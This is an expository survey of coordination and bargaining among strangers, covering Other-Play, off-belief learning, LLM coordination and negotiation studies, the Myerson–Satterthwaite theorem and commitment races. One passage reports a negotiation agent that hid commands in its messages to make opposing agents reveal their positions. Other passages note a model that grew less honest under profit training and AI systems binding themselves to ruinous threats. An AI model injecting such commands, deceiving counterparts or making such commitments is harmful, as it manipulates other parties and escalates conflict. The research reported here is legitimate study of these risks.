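Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers to illustrate the danger of relying on a convention that strangers don't share. Two players each pull a lever, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers look identical and are worth 1 point each, while the tenth is distinguishable and worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1 with each other, but they usually score nothing with strangers, who have usually settled on a different lever. Two strangers should both choose the tenth lever, since it is the only one that stands out and choosing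 at random among the other nine would earn them an average of 0.11.

Their training method, *Other-Play*, finds this answer by randomly relabelling the partner's options during practice. If *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the two players' strategies and *φ* is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, it looks for the pair that maximises the average of

*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)),

where *J* is the shared score. A private code does badly under this test, because half of it keeps getting scrambled.

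Hu and colleagues tried the method on Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and work together to play five suits in order for a maximum of 25 points. Some of the agents were also trained to predict which of their own cards were playable.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with independently trained partners |
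|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In a small test with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. One self-play agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its worst partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

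Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that Other-Play does not consistently choose between strategies that are equally good but incompatible, such as returning to the same hut or alternating. They proved that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the problem as researchers had framed it, but concluded that the framing must be wrong, since zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without arbitrary rules.

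The method also doesn't help when every option looks alike. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two agents tried to pick the same card out of five, with the colours and positions shuffled separately for each. Before choosing, the agents had seven steps in which each could see which part of the scene the other was attending to. Agents trained to use this cue coordinated better with new partners than agents trained with the other methods tested. Two people can do something similar by following each other's gaze. But each party must be able to tell what the other is looking at, which may be hard if the other's eyes, or the organs it uses instead, are unfamiliar.

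### The Cat and Dog game

Sometimes a party can do without a code by showing the thing itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, devised a small game to test whether agents recognise when to do this. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. She can also end the game, which earns the pair 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns them 0.5.

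Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Bob always guesses when he sees only the light, and *p* is the chance that he reads it as Alice intended, signalling earns on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

This is above 5 only when *p* is above 75%. Two strangers have no reason to prefer "on means cat" to "on means dog", so *p* is 50% and signalling earns nothing on average. Bob should guess only if he is at least 52.5% sure, so he should take the 0.5 if he knows they have no code.

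Agents trained by self-play used the light anyway. When Hu and colleagues paired ten of these agents with one another, about half the pairings earned 10 and the rest lost 10. The researchers' method, off-belief learning, trains agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if they were random. If Bob's partner acts at random, the light reveals nothing about the animal, but removing the wall still lets Bob see the animal. Agents trained this way removed the wall and earned 5 with every partner.

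This literal approach works surprisingly well. In Hanabi, agents that treated hints as plain facts about cards averaged 20.9 points, both with themselves and with independently trained partners. To measure what conventions add, Fukushima and Puphal compared how often plays failed with the failure rate predicted from the literal content of the hints alone. Plays failed 1.6 percentage points less often than predicted for these agents and 26 points less often for people. But the people came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so they were not really strangers.

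Guessing at a code in the first round is better than playing it safe if the game lasts at least three rounds and both players treat the first result as a precedent. Suppose Alice and Bob play ten rounds and see the result of each. If they guess in the first round and then keep whichever meaning the result revealed, they average 0 points in that round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. Removing the wall every time, which is the safe choice, earns 50.

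### Language models and "natural" codes

Two studies from November 2026 seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether language models can coordinate with strangers. In the first, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models several simple games, including Cat and Dog, and told them to do well with independently developed partners. Some models chose each move directly. Others wrote a program to play both roles, Alice and Bob, and the researchers paired Alice from one program with Bob from another.

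In one game where the models chose moves directly, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice. It wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, but it chose "light on" for cat because turning on the light was an action and the cat was the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code "the natural convention" and guessed dog.

The programs had the same problem. The table gives average scores in Cat and Dog, where removing the wall would have earned 5.

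| Model | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so the differences it shows between models are uncertain. The last column is firmer evidence of failure between strangers. About half of those games ended with a score of zero or less.

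Many programs relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which led to the opposite code. Alphabetical order also depends on language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Shared labels did help in another game, where nearly all the programs matched the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2 in order. They averaged 9.5 when playing with other models' programs, compared with the 8 they would have earned from the safe option. But models split in a game where two levers stood out for different reasons, one because it was worth slightly more than the rest and the other because it was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever worth more.

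Stronger models were not reliably better at recognizing the danger. The small model Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6% to 11% of trials. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at the lowest reasoning effort, but removed it 74% of the time at the highest.

Hayler and colleagues then added a short instruction to avoid any signal that could just as well mean the opposite. In a test with four models choosing moves directly, every pairing now earned exactly 5. In the ten-round version, however, the instruction made GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast play too safely. Paired with copies of themselves, they averaged 83 and 96 points without it but earned only 50 with it. The remedy also assumes that the developers have all agreed to use the same instruction, so it still depends on a shared convention, as Goyal and Janssen would have predicted.

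### Coding agents with time to revise

In the second study, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave newer models up to two hours to write, test and revise a program. The goal was for it to do well with programs from separate runs, but the models could test it only with partners they had built themselves. The models had no internet access and did not know what the other runs had produced. Each run received a differently worded prompt.

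One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks prepare dishes together and may not both know the recipe. The table compares the best of four earlier training methods with the range of scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each partner came from a separate run of the same method or model.

| Kitchen layout | Best earlier method | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
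| Demo cook, simple | 112 | 174 to 197 |
| Demo cook, wide | 62 | 162 to 211 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | 46 | 129 to 137 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 6 | 130 to 150 |
| Test-time convention, simple | 6 | 155 to 172 |
| Test-time convention, wide | 23 | 120 to 218 |

The last two layouts require the cooks to establish a convention while playing. Chirra and colleagues found programs that signalled an intended convention, detected when a partner departed from it and then tried another.

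In Yokai, a cooperative memory card game, the best coding agent also beat the earlier methods in all three versions. With nine cards and perfect memory, it scored 7.3 with independently produced partners, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method. With imperfect memory, two of the models beat a human reference score of 5.7, which came from only 25 games. Programs written by different models generally worked well together, and those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair.

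Hanabi was harder for the coding agents. Without instructions about conventions, they scored 18.7 to 19.5 with independently produced partners, while the best specialised method scored 24.4. But they were better than the specialised methods at using a code they were given. After reading a guide to human players' conventions, they scored between 18.2 and 20.3 with a bot that follows those conventions. The specialised methods, which could not read the guide, scored at most 5.6 with the same bot.

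The difference between the two studies doesn't seem to come only from newer models, since GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both, although more capable models did generally coordinate better within the second study. GPT-5.6 Sol usually relied on an arbitrary light signal in Cat and Dog, yet its Overcooked programs beat every earlier method in the comparison. Time to revise probably explains part of this, since Chirra and colleagues found that repeated revision seemed essential for consistently good results. A model writing a program can build a partner that behaves differently and see its plan fail, as Claude Fable 5.1 did.

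The tasks also differ in whether a player can recover from a misunderstanding. In a single round of Cat and Dog, Bob sees one light and cannot recover, while a cook can watch which ingredient the other picks up and change plans. Chirra and colleagues did not rerun Cat and Dog, so their results do not show that coding agents would avoid arbitrary codes in that game.

The models that wrote the programs may also have had more in common than strangers would, because they learned from overlapping collections of human text. Memory of the kitchens does not seem to explain the scores, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and the agents also did well in two new ones. But general ideas about what a cook holding an onion is likely to do next could still have helped, and a party from outside human culture might not share them.

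Both studies used only games in which the partners share every point, so neither tested whether the models would cooperate when they could gain by cheating. A model can be willing to cooperate but unable to make itself understood, or the reverse. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong code for its partner while trying to help. In CoopEval's one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, the newer models almost always defected, even though the meaning of each action was clear.

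## First offers when neither side knows the other's values

Two parties that understand each other and would both keep their word can still fail to trade, because they have to agree on a price and neither knows what the other would accept. Suppose Rose has a boat that Bill would like to buy, and each knows what the boat is worth to themselves but not to the other. If it is worth more to Bill, any price between the two values leaves both better off. But Rose gains by overstating what the boat is worth to her, and Bill gains by understating what it is worth to him.

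### Why some worthwhile trades fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no way of bargaining fully overcomes this problem. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object, under these conditions:

- Each side's value is private and independent of the other's, so knowing one says nothing about the other.
- Each value can fall anywhere within a range that both sides know, and the two ranges overlap.
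- Both sides care only about their average gain.
- Neither side takes part if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining game has an equilibrium in which a sale happens if and only if the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite covered every possible game at once by imagining a mediator who asks each side for its value in confidence and then plays that side's equilibrium strategy for it. The outcome is the same as in the original game. Neither side gains by lying to the mediator, because any lie that helped would also have been a profitable deviation in the original game, and an equilibrium has none. So they only had to prove that no mediator who gives both sides a reason to be honest can arrange every worthwhile sale.

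A game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson published in 1983 shows why traders have reason to misstate their values. Rose, the seller, and Bill, the buyer, each write down a price. If Bill's is at least as high as Rose's, they trade at the average of the two. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the boat is worth 0.3 to Rose, and Bill always writes his true value. If Rose writes 0.3, she gains about 0.12 on average. If she writes 0.53, she gains about 0.16. When she asks for slightly more than 0.3, she loses a sale only if the boat is worth barely more than 0.3 to Bill, and she gets a better price whenever they trade.

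Bill has the same reason to write less than his true value. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with value *s* asks for ⅔*s* + ¼ and a buyer with value *b* bids ⅔*b* + 1/12. The bid is at least as high as the asking price only when

*b* − *s* ≥ ¼.

| Worth to Rose | Worth to Bill | Rose asks | Bill bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.68 | Sale at 0.57 |
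| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.48 | Sale at 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.42 | No sale |

In the last row, a sale would have created a gain of 0.2. Only 56% of worthwhile sales take place in this equilibrium, but the missing ones are the least valuable. The average gain per meeting is 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 that would result if every worthwhile sale took place.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any other game does better with these values. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 per meeting on average, which equals the total gain from those sales. The same game also has a much worse equilibrium, in which Rose always asks for 1, Bill always bids 0 and they never trade, so two strangers would have to find their way to the better one.

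The loss can be larger with other ranges and probabilities, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best feasible rules always secure at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. Those rules depend on knowing how likely each value is, and strangers may not know this.

Once someone has chosen a fixed price, neither side needs to know the other's values. Each says yes or no, and neither gains by lying. Liu and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson that, under some technical conditions, fixed prices are the only rules that keep both sides honest whatever each believes about the other, leave neither side worse off, and need no outside money. The fixed price may be drawn by lottery.

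In the boat example, a fixed price of 0.5 yields 75% of the possible gains, not far below the 84% that the best rules yield. But a price of 0.9 yields only 27%, so whoever sets the price still has to know roughly what boats are worth.

A broker could use such knowledge, though perhaps not to benefit the traders. If Rose and Bill can deal only through a broker who wants the highest profit, the boat sells only if it is worth at least 0.5 more to Bill than to Rose. This restriction halves the total gain, and the broker keeps half of what remains.

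### What an opening offer gives away

In Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, Bill's bid reveals his value exactly. For example, he bids 0.55 only if the boat is worth 0.7 to him. This does him no harm, because the bargaining is already over. If Rose could answer with a new price, she would ask for just under 0.7. In a longer negotiation, Bill therefore has a reason to open with the same low offer whatever the boat is worth to him.

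Language models sometimes reveal their values in their first offers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargained over supply contracts, and only the buyer knew which of two types it was. When buyers opened, the two types made different offers, so a careful seller could have told them apart. The opening quantity was only moderately correlated with the final one (0.35 for one type and 0.31 for the other), so there was still a lot of bargaining afterwards.

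A buyer can show that a price is too high more convincingly by refusing it and waiting than by saying so. Suppose Rose has salt that is worth 10 to one kind of buyer and 4 to another, and a deal loses a fifth of its worth with each day of delay. She asks for 6, but would drop to 3 if she were sure that the buyer was the second kind. Both kinds would say that the salt is worth only 4. If Rose dropped her price after one day, a buyer who values the salt at 10 would wait too, because a gain of 7 tomorrow is worth 5.6 today and buying now gains only 4. If she holds out for three days, that gain of 7 is worth only about 3.6 today, so the first kind of buyer buys at once and anyone still waiting on the third day must be the second kind.

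The delay works like a costly gift. By the third day, it has reduced a deal's gain from 4 to about 2.

In 1985 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a similar problem, in which one side doesn't know how patient the other is. Suppose the salt is worth 10 to Bill, and he can pay 6 today or refuse and offer 4 tomorrow. If he counts tomorrow's gains at 95% of today's, refusing is worth 5.7 to him and accepting is worth 4. If he counts them at 60%, refusing is worth 3.6. A refusal therefore shows Rose that he is patient, and she may do better to take the 4 than to try to outwait him. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

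A delay is harder to interpret between complete strangers, because Rose must know roughly how much Bill loses by waiting. If he has plenty of salt at home or plans centuries ahead, she can't infer anything about his view of the offer from three days of silence.

When two parties must choose between two options and the worst result is to choose differently, they can use cheap talk to show which option each prefers, but it is much less useful for showing how strongly. Suppose Rose and Bill have to meet in one of two harbours. The north harbour is worth 0.9 to Rose and 0.4 to Bill, and the south harbour is worth 0.1 to her and 0.6 to him. North creates more total value, but if Rose could get her way by saying that she cares a lot, Bill would say that he does too. Heller and Kuzmics (2022), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, found that in equilibria that further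 talk cannot improve, players reveal only which option they prefer. They always coordinate, and they choose the option they both prefer if there is one. When they disagree, the choice doesn't depend on who cares more.

### What the two would have agreed to

Even if Rose and Bill knew each other's values, they would still have to divide the gain. John Nash proposed an answer in 1950. The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if there is no deal, *d*₁ for one and *d*₂ for the other. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement, worth *u*₁ and *u*₂ to them, that maximises

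(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

If Rose and Bill have 10 to share and get nothing without a deal, the split with the largest product of gains is 5 each, since 5 × 5 is more than 6 × 4. If Rose has an offer worth 4 elsewhere, she gets 7 and Bill gets 3, so each gains 3 from agreeing. She would get 8 if Bill believed her other offer was worth 6, so she has a reason to exaggerate it.

Nash showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions. It leaves no way to make one side better off without making the other worse off, gives parties in identical positions equal gains, doesn't change if the parties remove options they would not have chosen, and doesn't depend on the units in which each side measures its gains. The last condition is especially useful to strangers, who have no common scale for comparing their gains.

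*Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014) proposes that people cooperate without talking by working out what they would have agreed to if they could have talked, and then each doing their part. In this theory, they consider only agreements that neither side could break to its own advantage and the other's loss. Among these, they choose the one with the largest Nash product, measured against what they would get without an agreement.

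This does not lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a promise to cooperate there is never safe. But it does make a new prediction for what Misyak and Chater call the Boobytrap game, which adds a third option.

| Boobytrap game | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other sets boobytrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 30, 30 | 10, 40 | 30, 29 |
| **Defects** | 40, 10 | 20, 20 | −100, 9 |
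| **Sets boobytrap** | 29, 30 | 9, −100 | 29, 29 |

Setting a boobytrap is like cooperating, except that it scores 1 point less and heavily punishes a defector. A selfish player would never set one, because cooperating always scores 1 point more, and without boobytraps both players defect. But two players who could talk would see that setting boobytraps earns them 29 points each instead of 20, and that neither can exploit the other. They could do even better by setting boobytraps only slightly more than one time in 14, which is often enough to make defecting worse on average than cooperating.

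Misyak and Chater had 18 students play against changing, anonymous partners. The students defected 92.5% of the time in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but only 8.9% of the time in the Boobytrap game, where they set boobytraps 21.7% of the time and cooperated the rest of the time. At those rates, a defector earned about 8 points on average and a cooperator about 28, so fear of boobytraps is enough to explain why so few defected. It is harder to explain why anyone gave up points to set a boobytrap. Virtual bargaining is one possible explanation, and Misyak and Chater discuss others, including a wish to see a defector do badly.

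The students could also see both players' payoffs. Someone who doesn't know what the other party values, or what it would do without a deal, cannot work out what the two would have agreed to. The theory therefore suits strangers in a familiar situation better than parties that know nothing of each other.

### When the two disagree about fairness

Knowing all the values may not be enough either, because there are other reasonable ways to divide a gain. Suppose Rose and Bill have ten sacks of grain to share. Rose can use all ten, but Bill can use only five. Nash's solution gives them five each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a well-known alternative, divides the gains in proportion to the most each could have got, so Rose gets 6⅔ sacks and Bill gets 3⅓. If each insists on the more favourable rule, their demands add up to 11⅔ sacks and they get nothing.

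Rose could avoid this by accepting whatever Bill offers, but then he would have no reason to offer her a fair share. If she refuses every offer she thinks is unfair, she loses the whole deal over a small disagreement. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes accepting unfair terms only if the other side also gets less than it would have got from fair ones. Suppose Rose thinks that 12 each is fair, Bill thinks he should get 13 and she should get 11, and each gets 8 without a deal. They could settle for 10 for her and 11 for him. Bill then gets more than he would without a deal, but less than the 12 he would have got by accepting her idea of fairness.

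Rose can get the same effect by accepting unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose Bill proposes how to divide 10 and she thinks 5 each is fair. If he offers her 4 and keeps 6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. He then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, so he gains nothing by asking for more than half.

| Bill offers | Bill would keep | Rose accepts slightly less than | Rose's average |
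|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 83% of the time | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 71% of the time | 2.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 56% of the time | 0.6 |

This is better for her than always refusing such offers, which would leave her with nothing, and it still gives Bill no reason to make them.

The rule is wasteful when both sides are sincere. If Bill believes he deserves 6, he keeps offering 4, and about one deal in six fails. Rose then averages 3.3 instead of 4, and Bill averages 5 instead of 6. If each believes they deserve 7, Bill offers 3, and Rose refuses about 57% of the time.

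In the discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side the share the other thinks it deserves. Rose would get 4 and Bill would get 5, so they would waste only 1 instead of about 1.7. But under this rule Bill's share depends only on what Rose thinks is fair, so he loses nothing by claiming she deserves less, and he would do so if he were slightly spiteful. Yudkowsky's penalty gives him a reason not to make that claim.

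Both rules require Rose to know how much Bill would keep. If there are actually only 8 to share, his offer of 4 is an equal split, and she may refuse it by mistake. Yudkowsky points out that a penalty is useless if Bill can make the same unfair offer to someone else. The rule works best between two isolated parties whose gains are easy to see, and much less well when values are private.

### Rushing to make a binding demand

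A party can also try to win by making its demand impossible to withdraw. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one of them visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that parties that care only about consequences have a reason to bind themselves as early as possible, perhaps before they have learned or thought enough to choose a sensible demand.

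Suppose two parties will meet to divide 10. Before meeting, each can secretly bind itself to a demand or stay flexible. Two flexible parties take 5 each, and a flexible party accepts whatever a bound one leaves. If both have bound themselves to more than 5, they get nothing. Binding to a demand *D* above 5 is worthwhile if the chance that the other party has bound itself to the same demand is below (*D* − 5)/5. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each binds itself with that probability.

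| Demand | Chance that each binds itself | Meetings without a deal | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

Both parties lose more from being able to commit to a demand when that demand is greedier. Each would like the other to be unable to commit, but neither wants to be the only one without that ability.

Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with advanced AI systems that can change their own code, because they could make commitments that people can't. In his example, two such systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

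One objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that intelligent parties would foresee the danger and choose better commitments. He replies that they gain by committing before they have thought it through, so they may be less wise when they commit than they are later. Another objection is that people rarely make ruinous threats. He answers that people care about their reputations and find it hard to bind themselves completely, and that neither may be true of AI systems. He is not certain that the problem is serious, and the argument depends on how early and how firmly such systems could commit.

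The rule of sometimes refusing unfair offers is one possible remedy. If Rose accepts an offer of 4 slightly less than 5/6 of the time, whether or not Bill has bound himself, then binding himself to demand 6 earns him just under 5 on average. An even split would earn him 5, so he has no reason to bind himself. But this works only if Bill knows that Rose follows the rule, which a stranger wouldn't know.

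Another remedy is a waiting period before any commitment takes effect, so that each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. Both sides would have to adopt this procedure before they met. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) offered a third proposal, that a party could escape the other's influence by making its own commitment before trying to predict the other. According to a later note at the top of the post, that argument has a possibly fatal flaw, but the proposed solution might still stop a small clash between demands from becoming a disaster. The problem matters even more for parties that can only predict each other and never meet.

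### Opening offers in experiments

An opening offer can influence the other side as well as inform it. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler, who found that first offers shift the other side's expectations and predict the final price. In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026), more aggressive opening offers made a deal less likely but brought better terms when the two sides reached one.

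Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five language models from 2025. A seller posted a price, a buyer answered, and they could bargain for up to ten rounds without knowing each other's limits. In a third of the negotiations, no price could have benefited both sides. The table covers the rest, and its shares are of the gain from completed deals.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
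|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times the lowest price it would accept, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. It still completed the most deals, probably because it then lowered its price faster than the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the quickest concessions as a buyer and did worst on both measures. But with only five models, it is hard to separate the effect of a bold opening from the models' other skills. The instructions also recommended aggressive opening offers, and both sides could look up past market prices, which strangers could not do.

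Bold bargaining also led some opponents to accept deals they should have refused. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time when o3 was the buyer and no worthwhile deal existed.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested how much it helps to know the other side's limit. Five models each played against themselves in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, with messages and up to six rounds. The less-informed side got most of the gain, contrary to what game theory suggests. Buyers got 58% to 70% when only the seller knew both limits, and sellers got 62% to 68% when only the buyer knew both.

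The uninformed side opened with an offer beyond the other's true limit in about two thirds of negotiations, while the informed side opened more modestly and conceded more. Not knowing the other side's limit seems to have helped the models by leading them to ask for more. This rarely prevented a deal, since at least 97.5% of negotiations succeeded in every condition. But the buyer's limit was always above the seller's, and the ranges their limits were drawn from did not overlap, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply. In a market where many pairs have nothing to gain from trading, opening with such high demands could lose more deals.

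Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. It became better at bargaining but less honest. When they trained the buyer and the seller together, the split of the gain favoured the seller, and the total gain fell.

Friendliness can help secure a deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents, all based on GPT-4o mini and following instructions written by 253 people. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but claimed less in each one, while more dominant agents claimed more per deal. When there were several issues to trade off, the warm agents earned more overall because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal.

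Language models may also need to be told to cooperate. *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* reports success rates 50% to 80% lower without that instruction. In some settings, purpose-built programs negotiate better than language models. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in a simulated freight market. The models did significantly worse than the two best purpose-built programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and never did significantly better.

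In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, one agent claimed the most value by hiding commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. It ranked in the bottom 4% for how satisfied its opponents were with the negotiation. An agent that can be tricked this way cannot keep its values private, and parties that don't know each other cannot easily tell whether an opening message is an offer or an attack.

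## Similarity and readable source code in place of a shared history

A party that cannot trust anything a stranger tells it can still use its own reasoning as some evidence of how the stranger will act. If the two think alike and face the same choice, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that similar reasoning is enough for cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. He called this reasoning *superrationality*. He held that if the problem has one correct answer, everyone who reasons well will find it and will know that the others find it too. The players will therefore choose alike, so they only have to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. In the cap game, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection is worth 1, so both should give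 their caps.

Hofstadter tried the idea on 20 friends by letter. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their pairings with all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

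The argument predates its name. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) trace it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. They quote a summary by J. V. Howard, who compared the players to two good students working out the same sum.

But if the usual argument for defecting is sound, both students will decide to defect. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected instead that a rational player must allow for opponents who reason differently, and should be able to exploit their mistakes. His objection matters more for strangers. Even Hofstadter's own friends, who had a lot in common, did not all make the same choice.

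### Choices as evidence

Another version of the argument does not require the two players to think exactly alike. It has these premises:

- Rose and Bill reason in similar ways and face the same choice.
- Rose has not decided yet, so she does not know where such reasoning leads.
- If she decides to cooperate, that is evidence that Bill will cooperate too.
- She should choose the act with the best average result, given the evidence that choosing it would provide.
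- The higher chance that Bill cooperates is worth more to her than the 1 she gives up by cooperating.

This argument uses *evidential decision theory*. Under *causal decision theory*, only an act's effects matter. Rose's choice has no effect on Bill's, so defecting still dominates cooperating, however similar they are.

Causal theorists defend their rule with cases in which an act is a bad sign but does no harm. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for liquorice and heart disease, and liquorice itself is harmless. Someone who likes liquorice would be silly to give it up for the sake of their heart. Causal theorists think Rose's cooperation would likewise be a sign that Bill will cooperate, but would do nothing to make him cooperate.

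In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Evidential theorists take only the closed box, because people who do so usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Causal theorists take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

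The prisoner's dilemma between similar players has the same structure, with each player's choice serving as a prediction of the other's. Two evidential reasoners who play each other get 2 each, and two causal reasoners get 1 each. Causal theorists reply that each evidential reasoner chose badly, because defecting against the same partner would have yielded 3, and was lucky to have a partner who cooperated.

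Philosophers still disagree about whether similarity is a reason to cooperate. The case for cooperating is easiest to accept between exact copies, since two identical programs with identical inputs must make the same choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares built *functional decision theory* around such cases. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the procedure that it and its copies all run.

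### How alike the players must be

Let *s* be the probability that Bill makes the same change of choice as Rose. Suppose both intend to cooperate and Rose considers defecting instead. If Bill changes with her, she gets 1, and if he doesn't, she gets 3. Her average is

*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*.

She gets 2 by sticking with cooperation, so she has no reason to change if *s* is at least 1/2. If both intend to defect, switching to cooperation earns her 2*s* on average, compared with 1 for defecting, so mutual defection is stable only if *s* is at most 1/2.

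| *s* | Changing from cooperation (staying earns 2) | Changing from defection (staying earns 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, generalise this into a "similarity equilibrium", in which no player gains by changing strategy when others may change too. At *s* = 0 it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at *s* = 1 the players choose whatever is best for everyone to do. Between these extremes, some games with three options have no such equilibrium.

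The players need less similarity when cooperation creates more value. A player who gives up a cap loses 1 and the other player gains 2, so the similarity threshold is 1/2. If the other player gained 10 instead, the threshold would be 1/10.

*s* is different from the chance that the two players choose alike. Suppose Rose thinks there is a 60% chance that Bill's choice will match hers, whichever option she picks. Cooperating then earns her 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so she should defect even by the evidential rule. She needs a match rate above 75%, because two unconnected players who each toss a coin already match half the time.

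### How a stranger could know

Two parties that run the same program can be confident that *s* is high. Two that had the same training have some reason to think so. Complete strangers may have no evidence except that the other party also faces a choice.

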